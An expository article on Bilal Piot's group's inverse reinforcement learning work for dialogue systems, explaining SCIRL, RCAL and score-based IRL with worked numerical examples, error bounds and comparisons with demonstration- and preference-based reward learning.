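# Bilal Piot and score-based inverse reinforcement learning for dialogue systems

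## Learning a reward from demonstrations: the group's earlier work

Score-based inverse reinforcement learning uses scores for whole episodes of an automatic system's behaviour to work out what the system should aim for. Layla El Asri, Bilal Piot, Matthieu Geist, Romain Laroche and Olivier Pietquin presented it in 2016, in "Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning", and applied it to a system that books appointments by voice. The method takes a set of scored dialogues and finds a reward function, which gives a number to every situation that can arise in a dialogue, so that each dialogue's total is as close as possible to its score. The system can then learn to speak in the way that collects the most reward.

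Engineers normally write the reward function by hand. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, a doctoral thesis from the same research group, argues for an alternative because writing a reward takes two kinds of expertise. The writer must understand the task, including what counts as failure and how to weigh one drawback against another, and must know how to express this in a form that an optimisation method can use. For a complex task, it is expensive to bring both kinds of expertise into one team. A receptionist may be very good at booking appointments without knowing how many extra questions a successful booking is worth.

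Before 2016 the group had mostly tried to get the reward from demonstrations, that is, from records of an expert doing the task well.

### A small dialogue as a decision process

The standard framework for such problems is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. In a short booking dialogue, for example, the system asks which day the caller wants, the caller says Tuesday, the system asks for confirmation, the caller says yes, and the system books the slot. Three states are enough to model this dialogue: nothing known, day heard and slot booked. The actions are the things the system can say. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action, so they can account for a caller who mumbles or a speech recogniser that mistakes Tuesday for Thursday. "Markov"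 means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state.

Real dialogues have far too many states for anyone to list a reward for each, so the group describes a state by features, a handful of numbers, and computes the reward as their weighted sum:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₚφₚ(s)

The φ's are the features of state s and the θ's are their weights. Suppose the small dialogue has two features. "Waiting" equals 1 in the first two states and 0 in the last, and has a weight of −1. "Booked" equals 1 only in the last state and has a weight of 10.

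The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the return of the dialogue, its discounted sum of rewards, is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. If the system asks for the day a second time before confirming, the return drops to 4.58. Summing feature by feature gives the same result. The short dialogue contains 1.9 units of discounted waiting and 0.81 of discounted booking, and −1 × 1.9 + 10 × 0.81 = 6.2. A return is therefore a weighted sum of discounted feature totals, with the same weights as the reward, and nearly everything below depends on this.

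### Why demonstrations are difficult evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually means finding a reward function for which the expert's policy is optimal, but many reward functions qualify. In the state "day heard", the expert asks for confirmation and does not ask for the day again. This choice is optimal with the weights −1 and 10, with only a penalty for waiting, or with only a reward for bookings. It is also optimal with a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then optimal. Systems trained on these rewards would behave very differently. If the system could also hang up, for example, the penalty for waiting alone would make hanging up on the first turn the best policy.

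Computation was the other obstacle. Many IRL algorithms, starting with one that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, begin with a candidate reward, compute the optimal policy for it, compare the resulting feature totals with the expert's, adjust the reward and repeat. Each round requires solving a complete decision problem. In *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*, Geist (2016) considered it necessary to remove this step before using IRL on human–machine interaction. Data from people are scarce and costly, simulating a person is hard, and real users soon tire of talking to a system that is still experimenting.

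IRL also assumes that the expert acts at least nearly optimally. Call logs from a mediocre booking system do not meet this assumption, and an IRL algorithm that treated them as expert demonstrations would look for a reward under which the system's behavior is nearly optimal.

### SCIRL: reading a classifier's weights as a reward

In 2012, Edouard Klein, Geist, Piot and Pietquin proposed SCIRL (structured classification-based IRL), an algorithm that avoids the repeated solving, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. Piot and Pietquin worked at Supélec, a French engineering school, and at a joint laboratory of Georgia Tech and the French research agency CNRS in Metz. Geist was at Supélec in Metz, and Klein was affiliated with both Supélec and the LORIA laboratory in Nancy.

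SCIRL starts from plain imitation, in which a classifier learns from pairs of states and expert actions to predict what the expert would do. Many classifiers score each available action with a weighted sum of inputs and choose the action with the highest score. SCIRL uses as inputs, for each state and action, the discounted feature totals that follow if the system takes that action once and then behaves as the expert does. Klein and colleagues write these totals as μ(s, a) and call them the feature expectation.

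In the small dialogue, confirming in the state "day heard" gives discounted totals of 1 for waiting and 0.9 for booking, while asking for the day again gives 1.9 and 0.81. Training the classifier means finding weights that score the first pair above the second. A weighted sum of these totals is an expected return, so the same weights define a reward under which the expert's action has the higher return. With weights of −1 for waiting and 10 for booking, confirming scores 8 and asking again scores 6.2. The algorithm trains the classifier once, takes its weights θ, and outputs θ·φ(s) as the reward. It has to estimate μ, which amounts to evaluating one policy that has already been observed, but it never has to find an optimal policy.

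Klein and colleagues prove a bound on how far the expert can be from optimal under the reward that SCIRL outputs. Averaged over the states the expert visits, the shortfall is at most

C/(1−γ) × [ε_Q + ε_c × 2γ‖R‖/(1−γ)]

Here ε_c is the classifier's error rate, ε_Q measures the effect of errors in estimating μ, ‖R‖ is the largest absolute reward, and C grows when other policies can lead to states the expert seldom visits. The proof first bounds the shortfall using the possible gain from changing a single action and then returning to the expert's policy. It then splits that gain into parts due to estimation error and misclassification. With exact feature totals and a perfect classifier, the expert's policy is the only optimal one for the learned reward.

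The zero reward trivially satisfies the bound, a problem the paper addresses. With zero weights, the classifier would choose at random and have an error rate of 80% when there are five actions, so training would hardly ever stop there. Ruling out the zero reward doesn't identify the expert's actual reward, however. In the small dialogue, the penalty on waiting and the reward for bookings both classify the confirmation correctly.

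Demonstrations contain only the expert's actions, so they give no evidence about what follows any other action. Klein and colleagues fill this gap with a heuristic. They assume that any other action merely delays the expert's by one step, so its feature totals are γ times the expert's. For asking the day again, this gives the correct booking total but 0.9 units of waiting instead of 1.9. The return of an expert action exceeds γ times that return only if it is positive, so the classifier ends up looking for weights that give the expert's trajectories positive returns. A true reward made up entirely of penalties would fail this condition in every state. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover the heuristic, and the evidence for it is experimental.

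The main experiment used a simulated car on a busy three-lane motorway. The expert was a computed optimal policy for a handwritten reward that favoured speed and penalised leaving the road and, more heavily, collisions. SCIRL used 729 features, one for each combination of the car's position, the nearest vehicle's position and the speed, and between 9 and 400 expert transitions. Klein and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. After about a hundred transitions, SCIRL matched Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which used an exact model of the simulator and solved it in each of 70 rounds. Both came close to the expert. An ordinary classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten. One SCIRL run on 400 transitions was roughly a hundred times faster than the 70 rounds. These are strong results for so little data, but the demonstrations came from an optimal policy, and getting a driving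 policy from SCIRL's reward still required solving the decision problem once.

A year later, the same four authors, with Piot second, published *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013), which splits the job into two standard steps. A classifier first learns a score for each action, and a regression then turns those scores into a reward. Klein says the method has the same kind of guarantee as SCIRL and is simpler to use, because any off-the-shelf classifier and regressor will work. Van der Laan and two co-authors (2025) built a new algorithm on the same reduction in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, and reported results that equal or beat those of maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used alternative.

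### Is the reward worth estimating?

If a classifier can copy the expert directly, it isn't obvious why anyone should estimate a reward first. Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared the two approaches in theory and in experiments in *Learning from Demonstrations: Is It Worth Estimating a Reward Function?* (2013), the first of the papers Piot led.

Their theorem concerns pure imitation. If a classifier disagrees with the expert in a share ε of cases, and the training states follow the expert's long-run distribution, then its policy loses at most 2‖R‖ε/(1−γ)² relative to the expert, whatever the true reward is. The expert need not be optimal. In these bounds, estimating a reward only adds errors, because SCIRL's bound contains a similar term, multiplies it by a constant that can be much larger than 1, and adds the error in estimating the feature totals.

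I would not lean on that comparison, one is tempted to say, and the numbers bear the temptation out.

With γ = 0.99, the value used in the paper's experiments, an error rate of 1% already raises the imitation bound to the largest possible loss, and SCIRL's bound to about the same level. The imitation bound concerns the expert's true reward, while SCIRL's concerns the reward that SCIRL produced.

In their experiments, Piot and his co-authors generated 100 Garnets, which are random finite Markov decision processes, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. In each they computed an optimal expert and recorded a single trajectory of between 50 and 500 steps, repeating this 100 times for every length. They compared a plain classifier with SCIRL and with relative entropy IRL, an earlier algorithm that also needs some trajectories from a random policy. They scored each learner by the share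 of the expert's value it failed to reach.

The outcome depended on the shape of the hidden reward:

| Hidden reward | Result with the original dynamics |
|---|---|
| A random value for every state and action | The classifier did better as data increased |
| Zero for all but at most one in fifty state–action pairs | Both IRL algorithms improved, and the classifier got somewhat worse |
| A random value for each state, whatever the action | IRL did better still, and the classifier worse again |

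Piot and colleagues suggest that when rewards are everywhere, a wrong action does little harm because the next state offers similar rewards. When rewards are rare or depend only on where the system ends up, a single mistake can lead it off the expert's path for a long time. They offer this as an interpretation and say they have no proof.

In a further test, they changed the transition probabilities after learning, 50 times for each Garnet, while keeping the same set of reachable next states. A system with a reward can work out a new policy for the new conditions, whereas a copied policy stays the same. With sparse or state-only rewards and enough data, the IRL algorithms beat the original expert's unchanged policy, which is the best that perfect copying could achieve. This advantage suits dialogue because callers differ, and they suggest treating each person as a perturbed version of the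 same decision process. The comparison favours IRL in one respect, because its rewards were turned into policies by an exact solver that knew all the transition probabilities, and the classifier had no such solver.

### Building the reward into the classifier

In their next paper, *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) restricted every method to a fixed set of recorded transitions, even when it turned a reward into a policy. Piot was again first author and still in Metz, while Pietquin had moved to the University of Lille.

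Their algorithm, RCAL, is a classifier that takes some account of consequences. It relies on running the usual calculation backwards. If q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, then subtracting the discounted best value in the next state leaves the immediate reward:

r = q(s, a) − γ × max q(s′, a′)

In the small dialogue, confirming has the value 8 and the booked state 10, so 8 − 0.9 × 10 recovers the −1 for waiting. RCAL treats the classifier's numbers as if they were such values, computes the reward they imply for every recorded transition, and adds the average absolute size of these rewards to the quantity that training minimises. This pushes the classifier towards solutions in which few steps have any reward. The added term doesn't depend on who chose the action, so RCAL can also use data from random behaviour. RCAL builds its own features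 by adding up small decision trees, while SCIRL depends on features that the user picks. However, RCAL's training problem is no longer convex, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

On the motorway simulator with expert data alone, the IRL methods failed because the solver that had to turn their rewards into policies did not converge. RCAL beat the same classifier without the extra term. With 100 random trajectories of ten steps each added to the data, the solver converged and SCIRL performed about as well as RCAL, though RCAL needed less data to reach that level and used 30 trees, compared with SCIRL's 3,645 features. On 100 larger Garnets, with up to 100,000 states, RCAL performed best both with and without the random data. All of these tasks had sparse or fairly sparse rewards, which RCAL's extra term assumes, so the conditions favoured RCAL. The failure of the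 IRL methods shows a more general problem, which is that a good reward is of little use without enough data to optimise it.

The backwards calculation also links the two approaches formally. In *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin redefine both problems so that their solutions correspond one to one. The calculation, averaged over possible next states, converts between them. Their framework uses set-policies, which assign each state a set of acceptable actions rather than a single action, and it includes several existing algorithms as special cases. In their experiments, IRL algorithms from this framework outperformed both standard imitation and standard IRL, and gave more robust solutions. The equivalence holds between the redefined problems, but the practical differences of 2013 and 2014 remain, because moving from an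 action's value to a reward requires knowledge of the dynamics, or at least samples of them.

"Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning" came out online in May 2016 and in print in August 2017. Piot, its first author, and Pietquin were by then affiliated with both DeepMind in London and SequeL, a machine-learning team in Lille. Piot's later work returned to human judgements as a source of training data. dblp lists him as third of seven authors on "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" (2024) and as last of eighteen, including Geist, on "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" (2024).

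## How score-based inverse reinforcement learning works

SCIRL and RCAL both learn from an expert who does the task well. In score-based inverse reinforcement learning (SBIRL), a person only has to judge how well the task was done. Any policy, even a bad or random one, can produce the trajectories, so the logs of a system already in use will do. The judge gives each whole trajectory one score, and the method allows for errors in the scores. El Asri, Piot and colleagues (2016) argue in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rating a finished conversation is easier than producing the behaviour some earlier algorithms need. Those algorithms require random as well as expert behaviour to learn how the environment responds, and people find it hard to act badly or randomly on purpose, especially in front of another person. Dialogue researchers also already collect such ratings.

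### Turning scores into rewards

For the short booking dialogue, SBIRL would start from the feature totals of 1.9 and 0.81 and the score of 6.2, and look for the two weights. One dialogue gives one equation with two unknowns, so the method needs several scored dialogues.

For a trajectory h that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted feature totals are

μ(h) = φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + … + γᵀφ(s_T)

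and the return is again θ·μ(h). Given n trajectories with scores v₁ to vₙ, SBIRL chooses the weights θ that minimise the average squared gap between score and return:

(1/n) Σ (vᵢ − θ·μ(hᵢ))²

This is ordinary linear regression, with the score as the outcome and the feature totals as the inputs. It has a direct solution,

θ = [Σ μ(hᵢ)μ(hᵢ)ᵀ]⁻¹ Σ μ(hᵢ)vᵢ

provided that the matrix in brackets has an inverse. The regression uses neither the actions nor the transition probabilities. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then computes a policy for the reward θ·φ(s), which is the only point at which anyone has to solve the decision problem. Because the reward also applies to dialogues that nobody has scored, the system can keep learning from new ones.

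El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) introduced this regression, without Piot, in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*. They called it distance minimisation because it minimises the Euclidean distance between the scores and the returns. They had doubts about it, since a reward that ranks the dialogues correctly might be more useful than one that comes numerically close to the scores. They also attached rewards to transitions between states, whereas the 2016 paper attaches them to states. The 2016 paper keeps the squared distance and renames the method. It presents its analysis of how an error in fitting the scores carries over into the reward and then into the policy as its original contribution.

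*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) uses a regularised form of the same regression for a system that learns as it acts and receives only each episode's total reward. Its algorithms also select which policy to try next, and one favours policies whose totals are still uncertain. SBIRL instead learns from whatever trajectories have already been collected.

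### An example with two states

Suppose that there are two states, A and B, with true rewards of 2 and 4, and that the discount factor is 0.5. Each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so the two weights are simply the two rewards. The data consist of three trajectories of two steps each:

| Trajectory | Discounted total for A | Discounted total for B | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
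| A-B | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B-A | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| A-A | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

If the judge's scores equal the returns, least squares comes down to two equations for the rewards a and b:

3.5a + b = 11
a + 1.25b = 7

The solution is a = 2 and b = 4, the true rewards. Any two of the three trajectories would have been enough.

Suppose the judge gives A-A a 4 instead of a 3. The 11 becomes 12.5, and the estimated rewards become about 2.56 for A and 3.56 for B. No pair of rewards now fits all three scores, so the regression spreads the one-point error across them, predicting returns of 4.33 for A-B, 4.83 for B-A and 3.83 for A-A. The estimate for A rises because A-A contains only A, and the estimate for B falls to keep the predictions for A-B and B-A near 4 and 5. B still has the higher reward, so a system free to choose between the states would still choose B.

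### When scores do not determine the reward

If every trajectory is A-B, every score measures the same sum, a + 0.5b = 4. Rewards of 2 and 4 satisfy this, but so do 4 and 0, or 0 and 8. More A-B trajectories average out the judge's errors but don't determine a and b individually, and the matrix in the formula has no inverse.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the quantity that the regression minimises. Tikhonov (or ridge) regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the LASSO penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a very small penalty, ridge gives 3.2 for A and 1.6 for B, while the LASSO gives 4 and 0. Both answers fit the scores almost perfectly but rank the states the wrong way round. Regularisation makes the answer unique but doesn't add the missing evidence, so a system trained on either reward would steer towards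 A.

Determining p weights requires at least p trajectories whose feature totals are linearly independent. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) also note this in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*. Real systems can fail to meet this condition however many dialogues they record. In the 2012 booking system, one module always handed the conversation back to the module it had come from. Because one transition always followed the other, El Asri and colleagues had to use Tikhonov regularisation.

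Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider a learner that knows the exact return of every trajectory that can occur from a starting state. Like the 2012 paper, they let rewards depend on transitions. Apart from the rewards of transitions that can never occur, these returns determine the reward function up to potential shaping, which adds a reward on the way into a state and takes it back on the way out. With a discount of 0.5, for example, shaping could add 0.5 for entering some intermediate state and subtract 1 for leaving it a step later. The subtraction is worth 0.5 after discounting, so no trajectory's return changes. Shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The A-B data are far less complete than the returns this result assumes, because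 they leave out trajectories that the system could produce.

### From errors in the fit to errors in the policy

The guarantees for SBIRL assume that there is a true set of weights θ* such that every score equals the trajectory's return under those weights plus noise that averages zero. The judge can therefore be inconsistent, but not biased. If the judge in the example added one point to every score, each estimated reward would rise by two-thirds. This is harmless when all trajectories have the same length, but if the system can end the dialogue, the extra reward for each turn gives it an incentive to prolong the conversation.

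The analysis begins with ε, the amount by which the learned weights predict new scores worse than the true weights do, in mean squared error. Theorem 1 bounds the resulting error in the reward:

mean squared error of the reward ≤ (λ_M / λ_m) × ε

Here λ_M is the largest eigenvalue of the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ over the states where one measures the reward. It is large when a small error in the weights can cause a large error in the reward. The smallest eigenvalue of the average of μ(h)μ(h)ᵀ over trajectories is λ_m, which measures how precisely the data determine the combination of weights they constrain least.

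In the example, with the three trajectories equally common and the two states weighted equally, the ratio is about 1.7. The mistaken 4 for A-A gives ε = 0.28, so the theorem allows a mean squared reward error of up to 0.48, and the actual error is 0.25. If 99% of trajectories were A-B and 1% were B-A, the ratio would be about 112. If all of them were A-B, λ_m would be zero and the theorem would give no bound.

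One line in the printed proof of Theorem 1 bounds an unsquared error by λ_M/λ_m, but the correct factor is the square root of that ratio. The next line squares the error and has the right factor, so the theorem holds.

Theorem 2 moves on to the policy. It compares the true value of the best policy with the true value of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward:

mean squared loss of value ≤ 2(C₁ + C₂)/(1−γ)² × (λ_M / λ_m) × ε

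The proof uses the fact that the learned policy scores at least as high under the learned reward as the truly best policy does. Any loss under the true reward must therefore come from errors in the learned reward, which add up over the steps each policy takes. The factor 1/(1−γ)² accounts for this accumulation, since 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps over which the system plans. The constants C₁, for the truly best policy, and C₂, for the learned one, are each the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the distribution used to measure the reward error. If a policy spends all its time in a state that makes up 1% of that distribution, its constant is 100.

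Neither constant can be below 1, so with γ = 0.9 the factor in front of the reward error is at least 400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10, and a typical reward error of 0.1 allows a typical loss of 2. This is a worst case, and some errors cause no loss. For example, adding the same amount to every reward in a process that never ends changes no decision. El Asri and colleagues acknowledge that C₁ and C₂ are hard to estimate in practice, so the theorem is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for calculating it.

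Corollary 1 replaces ε with quantities that depend on the amount of data. It takes a result on linear regression from Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*, and gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

ε ≤ σ² × (p + 2√(p ln(9/δ)) + 2 ln(9/δ)) / n, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n

where p is the number of features, n the number of independently collected trajectories, σ the scale of the judge's noise and δ the accepted chance of failure. The noise must be subgaussian, which means that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve. Scores on a bounded scale meet this condition if the features are bounded too.

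Ignoring constants, the squared error scales as p/n, where p is the number of features and n is the number of trajectories. Twice as many features therefore require twice as many trajectories for the same accuracy, and halving the typical error requires four times as many. Because n counts whole trajectories, a fifty-turn dialogue counts the same as a five-turn one. "Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) says that an analysis based on the number of transitions would be wiser, though much harder.

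### How much data the guarantee requires

The corollary applies only when n ≥ 6ρ²p ln(9p/δ). The constant ρ limits how unusual any single trajectory's feature totals may be compared with the average. It equals 1 when all trajectories are equally unusual and is larger otherwise. With 100 features, 95% confidence and ρ at its minimum of 1, the condition requires about 5,900 trajectories. The version of the regression theorem that Hsu and colleagues published in 2011 has slightly smaller constants but would still require about 5,200.

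The synthetic tests in the 2016 paper have 100 features, one for each state, and use between 100 and 1,000 trajectories, which is too few for the corollary to apply. The error still fell as trajectories were added, which suggests that the corollary's condition is stricter than necessary. The tests are evidence for the method, but they do not check the bound.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, later studied the same regression. They fit a reward to the totals of whole trajectories by least squares and bound the error in a policy's expected return. Their bound depends on how often the policy takes each action in each state relative to how often that action occurs there in the data, rather than on a smallest eigenvalue. With A-B data alone, Theorem 1 gives no guarantee, but every reward that fits the scores predicts the right return for a policy that only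 produces A-B. The 2025 result assumes exact totals, and using the learned reward to choose a policy requires data that cover every candidate policy. Without that coverage, the regularised rewards of 3.2 and 1.6 lead the system towards A-A, which is not in the data.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, weaken that requirement with an algorithm that is pessimistic about poorly covered behaviour, so the data need to cover only the best policy well. They also compare learning from one noisy label per trajectory with learning from a reward at every step. With one label, the worst-case error for episodes of H steps is larger by a factor of H, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Ten-step episodes could therefore need about a hundred times as many trajectories. For systems that gather their own data, *Outcome-Based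 Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar factor of H under a coverage condition, and an exponential gap in another setting.

### When people do not score by adding up

The method assumes that a score is a discounted sum of rewards, but people may not judge that way. Suppose the judge in the example looks only at how a trajectory ends, and gives 4 for ending in B and 2 for ending in A. From one A-B scored 4 and one B-A scored 2, the regression assigns a reward of 4 to A and 0 to B. These rewards fit both scores exactly but reverse the judge's preference, because discounting gives the first state the most weight and so credits A for the trajectory that ended in B. Adding an A-A scored 2 raises B and lowers A until both are worth 1.78, and a system trained on that reward would not learn to favor either state.

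More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this error, because it comes from the linear model rather than from noise. Hsu and colleagues find that when the linear model is wrong, the regression estimate converges to the best linear fit for the mix of data at hand. In SBIRL, the learned reward can therefore change with the mix of trajectories, even if the judge stays the same. The 2016 assumption rules this problem out, so the corollary has no term for it.

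A richer description of the states can partly fix this problem. If "ended in A" and "ended in B" each have their own feature, rewards of 4 and 8 on those features reproduce the end-focused scores exactly, since both trajectories last two steps. But each extra feature increases the number of trajectories needed, and someone has to guess what the judge cares about.

Some ways of judging are much harder to learn from. Ren and Xie consider an outcome that counts as a success only if every step succeeds, as when one misheard detail ruins a booking. They prove that any method learning from a fixed set of trajectories may then need twice as many trajectories for each additional step, which means on the order of a million for twenty steps.

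El Asri and colleagues use regression instead of assigning each dialogue's score as a reward in its final state, because dialogues of very different lengths can end in the same state with similar scores. With γ = 0.9, a score of 8 given as a reward after 5 steps has a discounted value of 4.7 at the start of the dialogue, but only 1.6 if it is given after 15 steps. The judge already took length into account when giving both dialogues an 8, so discounting penalises the longer one a second time. Scaling up the later reward would correct this, but the same final state would then need a different reward for every dialogue length, and a reward function assigns only one reward to each state.

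A system can still learn from whole-trajectory scores without a reward function. Efroni and colleagues describe a policy-gradient method that makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. However, the method needs a score for every new episode, and they warn that when good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length.

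## Scores compared with demonstrations and preferences

El Asri and colleagues first tested SBIRL on artificial problems, where they knew the true reward and could measure how much value a learned policy lost. They generated 50 Garnets, each with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 possible next states for every state and action. Each state had a random reward between 0 and 1, and the discount factor was 0.9, so no return could exceed 10. They generated trajectories with a random policy and a 1% chance of ending at each step, for an average length of about 100 steps. To imitate a person scoring from 0 to 10, they added bell-shaped noise to each trajectory's true return and rounded the result to a whole number.

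### How many scores, and how noisy

El Asri and colleagues measured error as the difference in value between the best policy and the learned one, divided by the best policy's value. In one test, they set the standard deviation of the noise to 1 and increased the number of trajectories from 100 to 1,000. The error fell towards zero, though they plot it without giving exact numbers. In another test, they kept 500 trajectories and raised the noise from 0 to 5. Low noise did little harm, but both the error and its variation between runs grew with the noise.

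They describe noise of 1 as 10% of the highest possible score, but a rough estimate, which is not in their paper, suggests that it is larger than the differences the judge is trying to report. A reward drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. If successive rewards are more or less independent, the return of a long trajectory has a variance of (1/12)/(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44, and a standard deviation of about 0.66, so most returns lie between 3.7 and 6.3. Trajectories that stop early raise the overall spread to about 1.06, but a low score for a short trajectory mostly reflects its length and is poor evidence about which states are good.

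The falling error is therefore more impressive than "10%" implies. Noise of 5, at the other end of the range, is several times the spread of the returns and would put roughly a quarter of the simulated scores outside the scale. By the 2016 error bound, learning from scores that noisy would take about 25 times as many trajectories to match the accuracy reached with noise of 1.

### When scoring is worth its cost

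El Asri and colleagues then compared SBIRL with SCIRL and Projection, two algorithms that learn from demonstrations. SCIRL derives a reward from a classifier's weights, and Projection is a version of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method. They varied the quality of the behaviour by making the policy act at random in some states and optimally in the rest. All three algorithms received the same trajectories, but only SBIRL also received scores. The table gives the approximate share of states in which the policy had to act optimally for each of the other two algorithms to do as well as SBIRL.

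| Trajectories | Projection | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 40% |
| 500 | 80% | 55% |

The thresholds rise with the amount of data, probably because a judge's random errors average out over many scores, while more trajectories from a flawed policy only repeat its flaws.

These figures measure the value of the scores, but they don't compare the algorithms on equal information, because SBIRL had 300 or 500 extra scores. The judge also produced those scores the way SBIRL assumes, by adding up discounted rewards. The test favoured demonstrations in another respect, since the rewards depended only on the state, and IRL had its largest advantage over plain imitation under that condition in Piot's 2013 experiments.

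If someone has 300 recorded calls in which the operators chose well in most situations, the results suggest that paying for scores is a waste of money, because SCIRL would do at least as well without them. If the calls come from a system that chooses badly most of the time, paying a judge to score them is probably worthwhile. El Asri and colleagues therefore advise assessing the reliability of the data first. This is harder in a call centre than in a Garnet, because nobody in a call centre knows the optimal action. The experiment also did not account for the cost of scoring.

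Sometimes there are too few experts to learn from. In *Using Graph-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Identify Winning Strategies in Diplomacy Games*, Ahuja, Ng and Jaidka (2022) studied chats between players of Diplomacy, a strategy game about alliances and betrayal. Treating only the top three players in each game as experts would have discarded almost half the data, so they used SBIRL, with each player's game score at the end of a chat as the trajectory's score. The learned reward was higher on average for the eventual winner in 71% of cases, and in 79% when the features included each player's position in the network of conversations. The 71% figure is less informative than it looks, because the only feature used was the current difference in game scores and the winner was whoever had the higher score at the end. A player who was already ahead would usually be the right guess. Ahuja and colleagues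 did not train a policy on the reward.

### Few scores, many features

Burchfiel and colleagues, at Duke University, studied the same regression with much less data. Their guarantee makes no assumption about how the trajectories arose or whether the judge's errors average zero. If δ is the largest error in any score and ε the largest gap between a score and the fitted return, the learned policy loses at most

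2(δ + ε)

relative to the best policy. The condition is that the expected feature totals of both policies lie within the range of mixtures of the scored trajectories. For any such mixture, the learned reward misjudges the return by at most δ + ε. The factor of 2 appears because the reward may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the learned one.

In the two-state example, where the judge gave A-A a 4 instead of a 3, δ is 1 and ε is 0.33, so the Duke bound is 2.67. The true returns run only from 3 to 5, so the bound rules nothing out. A single bad score can make the bound uninformative, and extra data can't reduce δ, whereas the 2016 bound shrinks with more trajectories. But the Duke bound does cover a judge who is consistently too generous. Burchfiel and colleagues point out that, after the regression, one can calculate everything except the scoring error. However, checking the condition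 for the best policy would require knowing that policy.

For their experiments, they divided a satellite image into 1,350 squares and gave each a reward by hand, from 10 for road and 1 for grass down to −10 for trees. A synthetic judge scored random walks across the image. With five features, one for each type of terrain, nine walks were enough to produce a policy almost 0.8 times as good as the best one, even when noise could change each score by up to 100%. When the judge could give only five different scores, 30 walks produced a policy above 0.8. They also tried about 63,000 image features, too many to fit without regularisation. The LASSO, which sets most weights to zero, reached 0.88 with 30 noiseless scores, but performance dropped noticeably once the noise exceeded about an eighth of each score.

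Before computing these figures, Burchfiel and colleagues shifted all rewards so that the worst was zero, which makes grass worth 11 and road 20. A policy that stayed on grass forever would therefore score about 0.55, which serves as a baseline. Even so, nine noisy scores are very little data, though the problem had only five features, compared with 100 in the Garnets.

A further test checked whether the learned reward would carry over to new terrain. Three demonstrators crossed the left half of the image, taking the best action three-quarters of the time and a wrong turn otherwise. One got permanently stuck among trees, another escaped only half the time, and the third often drifted in a random direction. The learner had none of these handicaps and had to cross the right half. Burchfiel and colleagues report that it performed well there after up to 30 scored trajectories. IRL from demonstrations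 generally requires knowledge of how the demonstrator's actions turn out, since a detour may reflect a preference or a handicap, but the regression does not require this knowledge. They did not run any other algorithm, arguing that no fair comparison was possible, so the study shows that the method can work without establishing that it works better than others.

A learner could also generate its own trajectories to fill gaps in the data. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with exactly the desired feature totals is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They turn 3-SAT, a standard hard logic puzzle, into a decision process in which any policy that hits the target encodes a solution. However, the proof only covers policies that always take the same action in the same state. If a policy may choose actions at random, contradictory choices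 can cancel out on average, and linear programming can efficiently find a policy that hits the target, if one exists and the transition probabilities are known. Most learners also don't need to hit the target exactly, since any reasonably varied data would help.

### Scores or pairwise comparisons

Instead of scoring trajectories, a judge can look at two and pick the better one. El Asri and colleagues argued that scoring is less work because nobody has to compare every pair, and that each score implicitly compares a trajectory with all the others. Scoring 500 trajectories takes 500 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 124,750. The actual saving is smaller, since a learner can manage with a sample of the pairs. They also objected that preference-based methods learned a policy and not a reward. That was true of the 2011 method they cited, but the standard procedure for language models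 now begins by fitting a reward to people's comparisons.

That procedure usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference d between their returns:

P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

In the two-state example, B-A has a return of 5, A-B has 4, and A-A has 3. The judge would prefer B-A to A-B about 73% of the time and to A-A about 88% of the time. A single answer gives only the order. Estimating the size of the gap requires many answers, to measure how often judges disagree, whereas a single score includes a magnitude.

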